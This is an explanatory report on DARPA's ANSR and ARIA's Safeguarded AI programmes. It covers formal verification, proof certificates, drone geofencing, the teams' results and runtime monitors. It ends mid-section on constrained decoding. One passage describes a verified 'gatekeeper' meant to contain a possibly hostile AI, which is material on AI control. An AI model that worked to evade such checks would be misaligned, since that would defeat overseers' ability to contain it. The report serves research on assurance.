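# Public funding for neurosymbolic and guaranteed-safe AI: DARPA's ANSR and ARIA's Safeguarded AI

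## What are the two programmes, and what ideas do they fund?

Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR) and Safeguarded AI are government research programmes that fund AI systems whose good behaviour can be supported by argument or proof, as well as by testing. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, opened ANSR in June 2022. DARPA wants autonomous machines, such as reconnaissance drones, that commanders have good reason to trust. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds science and technology, launched Safeguarded AI in 2024. The original aim was to let safety-critical industries use very capable AI under mathematical guarantees. ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, lists the funding as £59m.

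### How the agencies spend money

President Eisenhower founded DARPA in 1958, after the shock of Sputnik. Contractors do the research, and a programme manager inside the agency chooses the topic and steers the work. According to DARPA (2016), managers generally stay four or five years, and their ID badges show their leaving dates. Most ideas for programmes come from the managers. The agency's leaders must approve a programme before funding it, and the manager sets milestones at the start that later help the agency decide whether to continue funding. Around 2016, DARPA employed about 100 managers on roughly 250 programmes, which lasted three to five years on average.

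DARPA expects some of its programmes to fail. It flew a hypersonic glider twice, in 2010 and 2011, and both flights ended after about nine minutes of a planned thirty. DARPA named the man in charge its Program Manager of the Year. John Launchbury, who then ran the office that later issued the ANSR call, said, "If none of our programs fail, we're not stretching far enough." DARPA is describing itself, so its account deserves some discount, but the turnover of managers it describes did happen at ANSR. Sandeep Neema was in charge when DARPA (2022) introduced the programme, and Alvaro Velasquez was managing it by the time of DARPA's *ANSRs to Hard AI Questions* (2023).

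The UK government's policy statement *Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA)* (2021) proposed an £800m agency modelled on DARPA, with managers on fixed terms of three to five years who could start and stop projects quickly. Ministers expected that most programmes might miss their aims. Section 3 of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022 lets ARIA give particular weight to research that could bring large benefits but "carries a high risk of failure". Unlike DARPA, ARIA has no defence ministry as its customer, and ministers do not pick its subjects. But Kathleen Fisher, ARIA's chief executive since February 2026, previously led the DARPA office that issued the ANSR call, according to ARIA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026).

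So when either agency launches a programme, it means that a manager believed in an idea and the leadership agreed to fund an attempt. This is fairly weak evidence that anyone in government expects the idea to work. Cancelling part of a programme is also normal.

### Why learned systems are hard to vouch for

A drone that delivers parcels near an airport, for example, must never enter the airport's airspace. A Fire Scout, an unmanned US military helicopter, made a similar incursion on 2 August 2010, when it stopped responding to commands during a test and entered protected airspace around Washington. *UAS Autonomous Hazard Mitigation through Assured Compliance with Conformance Criteria*, a NASA paper by Dill, Hayhurst and colleagues on keeping drones within limits, cites the incident as a well-known example.

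An engineer could train a neural network to fly the parcel drone. The network is a large set of adjustable numbers, and training changes them until the steering matches good examples. Nobody writes down a rule about airports, so there is no rule to look up afterwards. The network may have learned to avoid runways, or only to avoid long grey rectangles, in which case it would fail when snow covers the runway.

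DARPA's call for proposals, *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR)* (2022), lists general complaints about learned systems. These systems adapt poorly to new conditions, people cannot see how they work, and accidental or hostile changes to the input can cause errors. The most telling complaint seems to be that faults are hard to repair. When testers find one, engineers can do little except retrain the network, which may not remove the fault, or add a monitor that takes over in an emergency. A monitor keeps a drone safe, but frequent emergency landings would limit how many parcels the drone could deliver.

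DARPA also called the trend towards ever larger models unsustainable, but companies have kept enlarging them with great success. Its complaint that deep networks are hard to check has held up better. In *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI*, Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues (2026) still describe requirements on these networks as "notoriously difficult to check", because the available methods often need simplified assumptions or a great deal of computation.

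The older way to build the drone's pilot is to write rules by hand, such as "if the drone comes within 50 metres of the boundary, turn away". Engineers call such systems symbolic because they work with explicit rules, maps and equations. A person can read the rules, and software can check them against a requirement. But these systems can fail in situations their author did not foresee. For example, a temporary no-fly zone around a forest fire may be missing from the map. Hand-written rules also do badly at recognising things like smoke in raw camera images. DARPA pointed to Cyc, a long-running attempt to write down common-sense knowledge, which has tens of millions of rules and still falls short on many real-world tasks.

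Neurosymbolic AI combines neural networks, which learn from data, with explicit symbols, rules or programs that people can inspect and reason over. Chiatti and colleagues apply the label to AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system in which a network proposes steps of a mathematical proof and separate software checks them. They also apply it to a language model that writes a Python program and has an interpreter run it. Under a definition this broad, a system can count as neurosymbolic even if no one can vouch for it.

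The stage at which engineers introduce the requirement matters more. They can train a network without the requirement and examine it afterwards, or they can build the requirement into the network's structure. Options in between include a "shield" layer that gives zero probability to any forbidden output, which for the parcel drone would be any steering command that takes it over the line.

### Testing 10,000 flights and proving all of them

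Suppose the team flies the drone near the airport 10,000 times and it never crosses the line. If the chance of crossing were *p* per flight, the chance of 10,000 clean flights in a row would be (1 − *p*)^10,000, which drops below 5% once *p* passes about 3 in 10,000. So the team can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.03%. An operator who runs 10,000 flights a day could still have three incursions a day without contradicting the test results.

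Even this modest conclusion holds only if later flights resemble the tests. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver having to step in. One may infer that it probably fails less than once in a million miles (with about 63% confidence, by the arithmetic above). But human drivers may become more aggressive around such cars once they are used to them, and then the test miles no longer represent the conditions on the road. Deliberate attacks make the test results an even less reliable guide, because attackers look for cases that the testers missed.

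Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a stated requirement in every case its model covers. It needs a specification, a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. Here the specification is that the drone must never enter the zone. Verification also needs a world model, a mathematical description of the system's surroundings, including what is uncertain about them.

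A toy version of the drone shows how this works. A separate device on board tracks the drone's position and can cut the motors. In the world model, the drone flies level in still air, at no more than 15 metres per second and no higher than 45 metres. The device measures the position exactly and acts at once, and without power the drone falls. A fall from height *h* lasts √(2*h*/*g*) seconds, where *g* is 9.8 metres per second squared, so a drone moving at speed *v* travels *v*√(2*h*/*g*) metres horizontally before it hits the ground. That distance is greatest at the maximum speed and height, where it is 15 × 3.03, or about 45.5 metres. If the drone starts more than 46 metres from the zone and the device cuts the power at 46 metres, the drone always lands outside the zone.

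A few lines of algebra cover every speed, height and heading that the model allows, which is infinitely many flights, without any test flights. The proof doesn't apply in a strong tailwind, because the model doesn't include wind. Dalrymple and colleagues want world models that include more than one kind of uncertainty. Weather records give probabilities for gusts, but nobody can reliably estimate the probability that a stranger will use a jamming device, and the model has to allow for that too. The guarantee may then become an upper limit on the probability of harm, rather than a guarantee that harm will never occur.

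The algebra above is a very simple proof certificate, a piece of evidence that a system meets its specification under a given model. Certificates are often hard to find but easy to check. For example, finding two whole numbers larger than 1 that multiply to 8,633 takes a while with pencil and paper, but checking that 89 × 97 = 8,633 takes seconds. A proof checker, a small trusted program, can therefore accept or reject a proof regardless of who or what wrote it. Ammann builds on this in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's 2026 thesis, where AI does the laborious searching and people need to trust only the checker, the specification and the model.

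NASA has built something close to the toy device. Its Safeguard system (unrelated to ARIA's programme) continually calculates how far the drone would travel if its motors stopped, and signals for the flight to end at that distance from the forbidden area. It gives a warning somewhat earlier so the pilot or autopilot can turn away. Safeguard has its own position sensors, because a system that shares the autopilot's hardware can fail along with the autopilot. Tech Briefs reports that Safeguard's developers formally verified its central function, the detection of possible boundary violations. Dill and colleagues also flew the system and took care over the map coordinates that people load into it, since a proof doesn't protect anyone if the coordinates mark the wrong area. Together, these measures provide assurance, which is the evidence and argument that justify confidence in a system and may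 include proofs, tests and monitoring.

### Changing the AI, or putting a barrier around it

ANSR changes how the AI itself is built. DARPA asked researchers to build symbolic reasoning into both the training and the running of neural networks. The programme's public page, DARPA's *ANSR*, gives the hypothesis that many of machine learning's limits come from its inability to use background knowledge. An ANSR-style parcel drone would still learn from data, but it would also have explicit versions of the airspace map, the physics of its own flight and the rule about the airport. Engineers could then analyse parts of its decision-making directly. The hope is that the drone would be easier to vouch for and would also fly better in unfamiliar places.

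Safeguarded AI originally planned to put a checked barrier around a powerful AI without changing the AI itself. The idea belongs to a family of approaches that David Dalrymple, the programme's first director, and his colleagues call guaranteed-safe AI. These approaches combine a world model, a specification and a verifier to give a quantitative safety guarantee. Innovate UK's *Safeguarded AI*, which announced the first call for proposals, described the barrier as a "gatekeeper" and named nuclear power and passenger aviation as the standard to match. Under this plan, even an opaque general-purpose AI might design the parcel drone's controller, but the design would take effect only if it came with a valid safety guarantee. NASA's device is also a barrier, but it acts during the flight, whereas the gatekeeper would check the design before takeoff.

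The barrier is attractive because, if it is sound, a bad or even hostile AI inside it can waste time but cannot get a dangerous design through. Safety then depends on people getting the specification and the world model right. DARPA's complaint about emergency landings applies here too, at least in part. A barrier that rejects nearly everything is safe but useless, so somebody still has to make the AI inside good at producing designs that pass. The two programmes also overlap somewhat, since ANSR pays for formal analysis of the systems it builds.

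Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, combines both approaches in his project for the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences. The project would build general-purpose AI from well-understood components and verify it formally, as an alternative to deep learning.

### Timeline, 2022 to December 2026

- **24 February 2022:** The Act creating ARIA receives Royal Assent, as the UK government's *Explanatory Notes* (2022) record.
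- **1 June 2022:** DARPA opens the call for ANSR, with three planned phases of 18, 15 and 15 months.
- **5 January 2023:** This is the start date that DARPA told bidders to use in their budgets. Counting from it, the last phase would end in January 2027.
- **25 September 2023:** DARPA announces the ANSR teams.
- **Early 2024:** ARIA publishes its first thesis for Safeguarded AI, built on the gatekeeper. The programme gets under way in the middle of the year.
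- **June 2025:** In *Phase 1* (2025), ARIA looks for a single organisation to run the programme's machine-learning research with an £18m grant.
- **Late 2025:** ARIA drops that plan and turns towards mathematical tools, to which it moves the £18m.
- **May 2026:** Nora Ammann, who has by now succeeded Dalrymple as director, sets out a new thesis: tools that help AI agents produce proofs, and applications that start with cybersecurity.
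- **December 2026:** ARIA lists eight cybersecurity projects with £22m between them. Safeguarded AI has about a year left to run, to the end of 2027.

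## What did DARPA ask for in ANSR?

DARPA asked for AI that combines neural networks with symbolic reasoning, and for evidence that it would behave safely. Researchers had to demonstrate this on one difficult task, surveying a crowded part of a city with an autonomous drone.

### Why DARPA wanted both kinds of AI

Many of DARPA's complaints about neural networks, such as the difficulty of repairing them, would apply to any buyer, but some are specific to the military. DARPA pointed out that armed forces often have little training data and little access to large data centres. They also send machines to unfamiliar places and need to audit what the machines did. In *Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Reasoning*, a tutorial he gave while managing ANSR, Velasquez (2023) added that military simulators can take minutes or hours per run. If a network needs 10 million practice runs and each takes a minute,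 a single simulator would take 19 years to complete them.

DARPA suspected that machine learning was limited not only by a lack of background knowledge but also because networks treat each set of data as unrelated to the rest. Suppose a white van drives behind a building and a white van comes out on the other side. A person assumes it is the same van, because vans don't vanish when they are out of sight. A network that labels each image separately doesn't connect the two sightings. Networks that process whole videos can learn such connections from enough examples, so the problem DARPA suspected matters most where examples are scarce.

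Hand-written rules have trouble with camera images and unexpected situations, but engineers can assemble them from parts they have already checked. DARPA noted that such methods had hardened safety-critical systems against cyberattacks. Two road accidents in Velasquez's slides show why one might want both rules and neural networks. In one, a Google self-driving car assumed that a bus would yield, a mistake that a better camera network probably wouldn't have prevented. In the other, a Tesla's camera failed to pick out a white truck against a bright sky, and better rules about right of way wouldn't have helped.

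DARPA's earlier Assured Autonomy programme gave ANSR verification tools, monitors that detect when a learned component receives unfamiliar inputs, and a method for organising evidence into a safety argument. Engineers could use these to find faults and keep a faulty machine safe, but not to improve the machine's performance.

### How the two parts would work together

DARPA sketched a training method that alternates between adjusting a neural network's weights and searching for a combination of simple building blocks, such as equations or short programs, that would reproduce the same data. The software scores the network and this symbolic description together, adjusts the network again, and repeats until the description stops changing. The result is a trained network and a rough symbolic equivalent of what it has learned.

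When the finished system processes a new scene, its two parts exchange results until they reach an answer that fits both. For example, the network might place the white van on the far side of a river half a second after it was on the near side. The symbolic part uses a road map and a top speed for vans to rule this out, so the network has to produce another explanation, perhaps a second van.

Engineers could check the symbolic part against a specification, which is its main appeal for anyone who has to vouch for the drone. But this helps only if the symbolic part constrains what the drone does. If the network can override the rules, proving that they meet the specification gives little assurance about how the drone will fly.

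DARPA called its sketch "notional" and left researchers free to propose other designs. It cited two earlier results as grounds for confidence. In 2020, Anderson and colleagues built a system that learned to control a machine and expressed what it learned as a small program that people could read and verify. The system performed well in familiar surroundings and did not crash in unfamiliar ones. Gothoskar and colleagues used symbolic reasoning to correct a network's estimates of where objects were and which way they faced, and in several cases accuracy rose 30–40% above the baseline. Both results are encouraging, but each concerns a single component, while the mission needs many components to work together in an unprepared environment.

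### The mission

Soldiers now scout a city district by going there or by flying a drone remotely. The drone only sends back video, so someone has to watch it, tell fighters from bystanders, work out what people are doing, decide where to look next, and keep the drone hidden and undamaged. DARPA wanted a system that does all of this once a soldier has chosen the area. The system would build a "common operating picture", a shared and regularly updated account of who and what is where, including which routes look safe.

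Suppose the soldier chooses six blocks around a market. The drone starts with a street map, facts about how people and vehicles move, the mission's requirements and the rules of engagement. It plans a route between the buildings and comes across two men unloading long boxes from a truck. Perception is enough to recognise the men, the truck and the boxes. To judge whether the men are delivering weapons or curtain rails, the drone needs context, such as what the building is for and where the truck came from. If it decides it needs a view from the other side, it has to find a path that avoids both the overhead cables and being noticed. It then updates its understanding of the scene, which affects where it should look next.

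DARPA wrote that the drone would also carry an "effects payload", to shorten the time between spotting something and acting on it. "Effects" is military language for what a force does to a target, which could be a strike or something milder, such as jamming a radio. A human "on-the-loop" would "gate" the delivery. "On-the-loop" usually means that a supervisor can step in, whereas "gate" suggests that nothing happens without approval, so it is hard to tell how much human control DARPA had in mind. In its press statement two days later, DARPA described the survey of the city but did not mention the payload.

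DARPA asked for strong guarantees of both collision avoidance and mission performance because of the payload. Collision avoidance is much easier to specify. "Stay two metres from every solid object" is precise enough to support a proof, given a model of the drone and the street. Nobody has a comparable formula for "this man is a fighter", and mistaking a bystander for a fighter could get the bystander killed.

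### What DARPA means by "trustworthy"

DARPA calls a system trustworthy if it has three properties. One is that it must be "robust to domain-informed and adversarial perturbations", where a perturbation is a change in the surroundings or the input. Domain-informed perturbations are changes that someone who knows the place would expect, such as market stalls that appear on Saturdays. Adversarial perturbations are changes an opponent makes to cause a mistake, such as by draping a truck in a pattern that confuses the camera.

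Testers can measure robustness fairly directly. They score the system on scenes like those in its training, change the types of vehicles or the way people move, and score it again. DARPA set a target of less than 5% degradation. If that means percentage points, a drop from 80% correct to 76% would pass, but it would just miss if the 5% is a share of the original score. The choice of changes matters more, because almost any system will seem robust if the changes are small. A system that recognises very little also has little accuracy to lose, so the figure is informative only when the starting score is good.

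A trustworthy system also needs an assurance framework that produces and analyses "heterogenous evidence" about safety and risk, including proofs, simulations and tests. DARPA asked researchers to divide the conditions that the drone might meet into an "assured region", where the evidence shows that it meets its specification, and a region of no assurance, where they would estimate the risk. Suppose the drone may face winds of up to 12 metres per second, and a proof that it stays two metres from walls holds for winds of up to 8. One could then measure the assurance by how much of the mission the proof covers, and by whether anyone can make the drone break its specification in winds below 8.

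DARPA wanted the assured region to be as large as possible, and it invited methods that enlarge it by changing either the system or the specification. Changes to the specification deserve some suspicion. If the required clearance shrinks to one metre, the proof might hold for winds of up to 10, but it would guarantee less clearance.

The last property is that the system be "predictable with respect to some specification and models of 'fitness'". This is the vaguest part of the definition, but "fitness" presumably means how well the system suits its task. Engineers could reasonably measure predictability by writing down in advance how the drone will behave and how well it will do, then comparing the forecast with its flights. Because a drone that crashes every time is also predictable, this property is worth little without a demanding specification.

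It also fits awkwardly with DARPA's informal account of trust, which is confidence that a machine can perform an "underspecified task". A soldier who asks a drone what is going on around the market has not given it a specification. Somebody has to translate the request into precise requirements, and the evidence will cover only what those requirements capture.

DARPA admitted that trustworthiness is hard to quantify and made measuring it a research topic for the programme's testers. In February 2023, eight months after the call, Velasquez still listed how to measure neurosymbolic AI among the field's open problems. So the 5% target covers one measurable part of trustworthiness, and nobody could quantify trustworthiness as a whole.

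### The teams and how their work connects

ANSR has four technical areas, which are the separately funded parts of the programme. DARPA announced the teams in September 2023.

| Technical area | What the teams provide | Teams |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Algorithms and Architectures (TA1) | Hybrid AI for perception, planning and control | Carnegie Mellon; Collins Aerospace; Monash; SRI International; UC Berkeley; UCLA; Central Florida; Vanderbilt |
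| Specification and Assurance (TA2) | Proofs, other evidence and estimates of risk | Collins Aerospace; SRI International; UC Berkeley; Vanderbilt |
| Platforms and Capability Demonstration (TA3) | The drone, its simulator, data and practice problems | Systems & Technology Research (STR) |
| Assurance Assays and Evaluation (TA4) | Measurements, and attacks on the other teams' claims | Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory |

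DARPA wanted the platform team to start by supplying a drone that can already navigate with ordinary software, a simulated copy of it, and problems for the other teams to solve. If the problem is to fly down a narrow alley, an algorithms team builds a hybrid controller for it. An assurance team then translates the controller into a form that formal tools can analyse, such as a state machine (a list of situations and the allowed moves between them) or a set of equations. The assurance team checks this translation against the mission's requirements and works out where the controller is safe.

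The Johns Hopkins laboratory then acts as the red team and tries to prove the claim wrong. It might hang laundry across the alley or feed the camera misleading images. If the drone hits a wall under conditions that the assurance team had called safe, the argument contains a mistake, possibly in the translation. The testers can also learn about the risk from a crash under other conditions, but that wouldn't disprove the argument. In both cases the builders get an example to work on.

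All four organisations that provide assurance also build algorithms. This lets a team design a controller that its own tools can analyse, but it also means that a team may vouch for its own system. DARPA let bidders combine these two jobs in one proposal and ruled out every other combination, so the testing was done by separate teams, though DARPA pays both the builders and the testers. SRI International, a research institute in California, is one of the four, and its *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (DARPA)* gives SRI's share as $5.4m.

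### Phases and targets

DARPA planned to spend the first 18 months in simulators, including multi-player games. It split the mission into three experiments and made each one easier than the real thing:

- The system steers itself safely, but receives perfect information about its surroundings.
- The system interprets the scene and people's activities, while a human guides the steering.
- The system assembles the operating picture, with perfect information and a human guiding the steering.

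This is a sensible way to find out which part is failing. But good results here are weak evidence of how a complete drone would perform, because a controller that avoids every obstacle it knows about can still hit a cable that the camera missed.

The second phase lasts 15 months and combines the parts, so their errors compound. If the system identifies objects correctly 90% of the time, and interprets the activity correctly in 90% of those cases, it gets both right only 81% of the time. DARPA proposed to measure how complete, accurate and timely the operating picture is, how efficiently the drone scans the area, how much human effort the mission takes, and how long it takes to get from sensing to "effects". It would also measure whether the assurance claims are true. The last phase, also 15 months long, moves to live exercises at military sites, with feedback from soldiers.

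Besides the 5% limit on degradation, DARPA targeted an "order of magnitude improvement over current baselines". It used a remotely piloted drone with the best machine learning of the time as the comparison. DARPA projected that such a drone would recognise 60% of objects correctly, given a moderate amount of training data. For recognising activities, DARPA cited an accuracy of 30–40% or less on a 2020 benchmark.

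Accuracy can't rise tenfold from 60%, so DARPA probably meant a tenfold cut in errors. That would raise the drone's accuracy to 96% for objects and to 93% or 94% for activities. A tenfold gain in speed could mean that a picture that used to take an hour is ready in six minutes. These goals were ambitious in 2022. Meeting them against the same baselines would be less impressive in 2026, because ordinary vision systems have also improved. But DARPA left the testers to identify the baselines, so they can use newer ones. DARPA also warned bidders that it might use these measures to decide whether to keep funding the programme.

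### Managers and current status

Sandeep Neema managed ANSR for only a few months after the June 2022 call. By November, DARPA (2022) was introducing Alvaro Velasquez on its podcast as a new manager who had inherited the programme. The change therefore came before the January 2023 start date that bidders had used. DARPA's staff page still listed ANSR among Velasquez's programmes in August 2025, and DARPA has not publicly named a successor. If he stays for the usual four or five years, he will leave in late 2026 or 2027.

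As of December 2026, DARPA has not said whether ANSR is still running, has finished or has been extended, or whether another part of the military has taken it over. In February 2026, its programme page had no end date or notice of completion. ANSR is most likely in its last phase or winding down.

The best evidence for ANSR's dates is HigherGov's *HR001122D0001-HR001123F0015*, a public record of the order for the testing work at Johns Hopkins. The work began on 1 April 2023, and the order runs to 31 March 2026, with a possible extension to 31 March 2027. The extension would bring the work to exactly 48 months, the combined length of ANSR's three phases. On that schedule, the live exercises would fall between January 2026 and March 2027. The record dates from February 2025, so it doesn't show whether DARPA went ahead with the final year.

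ANSR's budget also fell sharply for 2026. Forecast International's *Intelligent Partnership in War* (2025) attributes the drop to a reshuffle of DARPA's accounts and, probably, to the programme nearing its end. A different DARPA office has a newer, separate programme on high-assurance learning and reasoning, which Grosof presented to bidders in February 2026 in *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)* (2026).

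The lack of news about ANSR is weak evidence that it has failed. DARPA required every team to deliver a report after each phase and a final technical report, but these go to the government. It also expected that some teams would need its permission before publishing any results.

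## What have ANSR's teams built, and how well does it work?

ANSR's teams have built a simulated suburb for testing drones, a drone that searches it for particular cars, and software that proves facts about a drone's controller. In the clearest result, Monash University's simulated drone found 62% of its targets, compared with 30% for a system assembled from standard parts. Results on real machines are much more limited. Some public descriptions of the teams' work contain no measurements. SRI, for example, describes its system, TrinityNS, only as a combination of foundation models (large networks trained on very broad data), logic programming and generative AI.

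### A simulated suburb

Systems & Technology Research, the company that supplies ANSR's drone platform, built the simulator with Microsoft. *Simulation-based Scenario Generation for Robust Hybrid AI for Autonomy* (Keno, Pioch and colleagues, 2024) describes how the simulator supplies camera images for neural networks and a structured mission description for symbolic software. A mission might be to find a red sedan with a white garage on its right. The description gives the probability that the car is in each part of the map and marks zones the drone must not enter.

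The designers can make a mission harder by putting a matching car just outside the search area, adding snow that hides a car's colour, or closing a street to the drone while the target drives along it.

For DARPA's separate tests of perception and flying, the simulator gives perception teams a safe flight path that is certain to pass the target car. It gives flying teams the car's exact position as soon as the car comes into a camera's view.

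The simulator produced more than 9,000 scenario variations for "Evaluation 1", an interim test in ANSR's first phase. If all the teams faced the same scenarios, their scores would be the best available measure of the programme as a whole. Keno and colleagues describe the scenarios but don't give any team's scores. A team's own paper is weaker evidence, because the team chooses the comparison and what to publish. In 2024, flights with a physical drone were still only planned.

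### Monash's search drone

*NEUSIS* (Cai, Rojas Cardenas et al., 2024) describes the Monash drone system, which ANSR funded. The drone has five minutes to find several cars in an area 500 metres square, using descriptions such as "red SUV".

A language model turns each description into a short Python program. The program might find every vehicle in the picture, keep the SUVs, and then keep only the red ones. Neural networks find and classify the vehicles, and a depth sensor helps locate them.

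These detections contain many mistakes, so the drone passes them through a world model. Simple rules discard any car detected high above the ground or inside a wall. The world model also combines repeated sightings of the same car, so that three sightings of a red car can outweigh one of an orange car. The drone reports a car only when the probability of a match is high enough.

The planner is entirely symbolic. An optimisation program weighs each area's chance of containing a target against its size and the flying time, then chooses the order in which to visit them. A*, a standard shortest-path algorithm, then plots a route around buildings and keep-out zones.

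Cai and colleagues compared NEUSIS with two components from ANSR's original kit. YOLO-World is a network that finds objects from text descriptions, and Fields2Cover is a planner for farm vehicles that sweeps an area in rows. A target counted as found if the drone reported it within five metres of its true position. The team also tried mixtures of the two systems:

| Planner | Recognition | World model | Targets found |
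| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fields2Cover | YOLO-World | No | 29.6% |
| NEUSIS | YOLO-World | No | 31.7% |
| Fields2Cover | NEUSIS | No | 36.2% |
| Fields2Cover | NEUSIS | Yes | 36.3% |
| NEUSIS | NEUSIS | No | 40.3% |
| NEUSIS | NEUSIS | Yes | 61.8% |

The standard system's 29.6% overstates how well it performed, because it made many false reports and a target still counted as found if any one report happened to be right. On the F1 score, which also penalises false reports, NEUSIS scored 52 out of 100 at the end of a mission and the standard system scored 4.

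The world model added more than 21 percentage points with the NEUSIS planner and almost nothing with Fields2Cover. Cai and colleagues note that their planner's routes show each car from more directions, which gives the world model more sightings to combine. But a version that applied only the physical rules, without combining sightings, already found 59.8% of targets. So the rules seem to account for most of the gain, and it's unclear why they helped so little with Fields2Cover. The team also turned on object-tracking software along with the world model, which may explain part of the gain.

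Background knowledge helped the planner too. In a separate test, the simulator reported every target within 25 metres of the drone, so recognition couldn't fail. The drone found 21% of targets when it visited the areas in random order, and 44% when it used the mission's probabilities to choose the order. Optimising the route and the time in each area raised this to 53%. For this simulated suburb, the results support DARPA's hypothesis that a lack of background knowledge limits machine learning.

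The task was much easier than DARPA's mission. The drone had an exact three-dimensional map of the obstacles and accurate readings of its own position. It looked for cars in eight colours and two body types, and did not have to work out what people were doing. The share of missed targets fell from 70% with the standard system to 38%, a drop of just under half. DARPA wanted a tenfold improvement by the end of the programme, although it did not define that goal in terms of missed targets.

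The scores also provide little evidence about assurance. The planner treats keep-out zones like walls, so its routes avoid them if the map is right. But Cai and colleagues measured cars found and search time, not how often the drone entered a zone. They also gave no separate scores for snow or fog, so readers can't compare the results with DARPA's 5% limit on degradation.

### Proving things about a controller

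Vanderbilt University's team works more directly on proof. It uses behaviour trees, which are controllers made of simple checks and actions that a robot repeatedly runs through from the top. A drone's tree might first check whether the battery is critical and, if so, land the drone. Otherwise it checks whether the drone has reached its goal and, if not, chooses a move. A neural network can make one of these decisions, such as choosing the move, while the rest of the tree stays readable.

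*BehaVerify* (Serbinowska, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that checks such trees, including any networks inside them. The paper acknowledges a DARPA contract but doesn't name ANSR. The contract number starts with the same characters as the number of Monash's ANSR award, so ANSR probably paid for some of the work.

They tested the tool on a drone that moves around a 10 × 10 grid with 22 obstacles. The network receives the drone's row and column and those of its goal. Each of these four numbers has ten possible values, so there are only 10,000 possible inputs. BehaVerify runs the network on all of them and records the outputs in a table. A model checker, a program that explores every sequence of events a model allows, can then use the table in place of the network. The result is exact for that network because no step uses an approximation.

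The team trained two networks, one that matched all of its training examples and one that matched 99.95% of them. The tool took under a second per network to prove that neither would ever steer the drone into an obstacle. It also proved that the first network would always guide the drone to any goal that wasn't inside an obstacle. For the second network, it found a counterexample in which the drone stops and never arrives.

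A network like this always gives the same answer to the same input. If it wrongly tells the drone to stay put, the drone's position doesn't change, so the network receives the same input at the next step and gives the same wrong answer. One bad answer in 2,000 can therefore end a mission. Testing 1,000 random inputs would have about a 61% chance of missing an error that rare.

The table method works only when a network has few possible inputs. Adding height, with ten possible values for the drone and ten for the goal, would increase the table from 10,000 rows to a million. There are more than 10^120 possible black-and-white images of 20 × 20 pixels. So the method suits networks that receive coordinates but can't cover networks that receive camera images. BehaVerify has other modes that translate a network's arithmetic into formulas, but the team did not use them in these experiments.

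BehaVerify handles large trees better than large inputs. It treats a complete pass through the tree as one step, which let it check a property of a tree with 2,055 nodes in just over two seconds. Without this shortcut, it exceeded its five-minute limit on a tree with 519 nodes. *Formalizing Stateful Behavior Trees* (2024), an earlier paper on the theory behind the tool, reports checks on trees of 20,000 nodes, compared with 200 for a rival tool.

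The tool also found a fault in a drone controller that contained no neural network. Serbinowska and colleagues recreated the controller, a behaviour tree published by another researcher, as closely as they could. They found that the drone would not always land when its battery became critical, because the tree could resume an earlier task and skip the battery check. The original specification did not mention the battery, so proving that the tree met it would not have revealed the fault.

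The wording of a specification also matters. A drone that moves at random can always still reach its goal, but it will not necessarily do so, because it might fly back and forth between north and south forever. Someone who proved that the drone can always reach its goal would be wrong to read this as proof that it eventually will.

BehaVerify can turn a checked tree into Python code for a robot, and the team has run such code on real quadcopters and underwater vehicles. This is the best evidence that any of the work has run outside a simulator. But Serbinowska and colleagues give no success rates or safety figures for those vehicles, so all the measured results come from computer models.

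### Catching mistakes during a mission

Engineers can also check a system while it runs. Serbinowska, Tumlin and colleagues built monitors that do this for behaviour trees in *Verification of Behavior Trees with Contingency Monitors* (2024). The monitors detect when a tree breaks a rule, such as "after a low-battery warning, land before starting another search", so that the tree can correct itself. They run about as fast as monitors from existing tools, and BehaVerify can check a tree and its monitor together.

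A monitor of this kind checks decisions, and it may not detect an error in perception, such as a cable that the camera network missed. Monitoring the camera network itself is harder, because the monitor usually has no correct answer to compare the network's output against. It has to rely on indirect signs of trouble, such as an unfamiliar scene or poor light.

*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025), which is not known to be ANSR work, analyses an aircraft that taxis using a neural network that processes camera images. The aircraft had a low probability of error in bright conditions and an extremely high one in the dark. The researchers found this only because they modelled the two conditions separately. An overall score can hide such a difference. If a network is right 99% of the time in daylight and 50% of the time at night, and nine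 in ten test images show daylight, it scores 94% overall.

The same researchers studied a small racing car. Its worst-case probability of error was 7% on a clockwise loop and 34% on an anticlockwise one. They caution that these figures come from simplified models. They run their analysis before the vehicle sets off, so it isn't a monitor, but engineers can use it to identify which conditions a monitor should look for.

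*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) is a research agenda with a coauthor at Vanderbilt. It proposes that perception software should report how uncertain it is and when its assumptions no longer hold. The software should be able to answer "unknown" instead of passing a guess to the planner as fact. A monitor could then hand control to a simpler controller that engineers have verified.

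### Making a network's output obey a rule

Another approach is to prevent forbidden outputs. Chiatti and colleagues describe methods that turn a logical rule into a graded penalty during training. A network trained this way breaks the rule less often but may still break it. To rule out violations, engineers have to restrict what the network can output.

A common way to restrict a language model is to block, at each step, any word that would make it impossible to obey the rule. The output then always obeys the rule, but it can be strange. Suppose a model plans a drone's route in two steps. It starts with "left" 90% of the time, then nearly always continues "across the zone", with a 1% chance of "hover". The other 10% of the time, it starts with "right" and always continues "around the zone". The rule forbids crossing the zone.

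The model can still start with "left", because "left, hover" is legal, but hovering is then its only option. The word-by-word method therefore chooses "left, hover", which is legal but does nothing useful, 90% of the time. The model originally gave that plan a probability of only 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, and it gave "right, around the zone" a probability of 0.1. If one discards the illegal plans, hovering should come up about 8% of the time.

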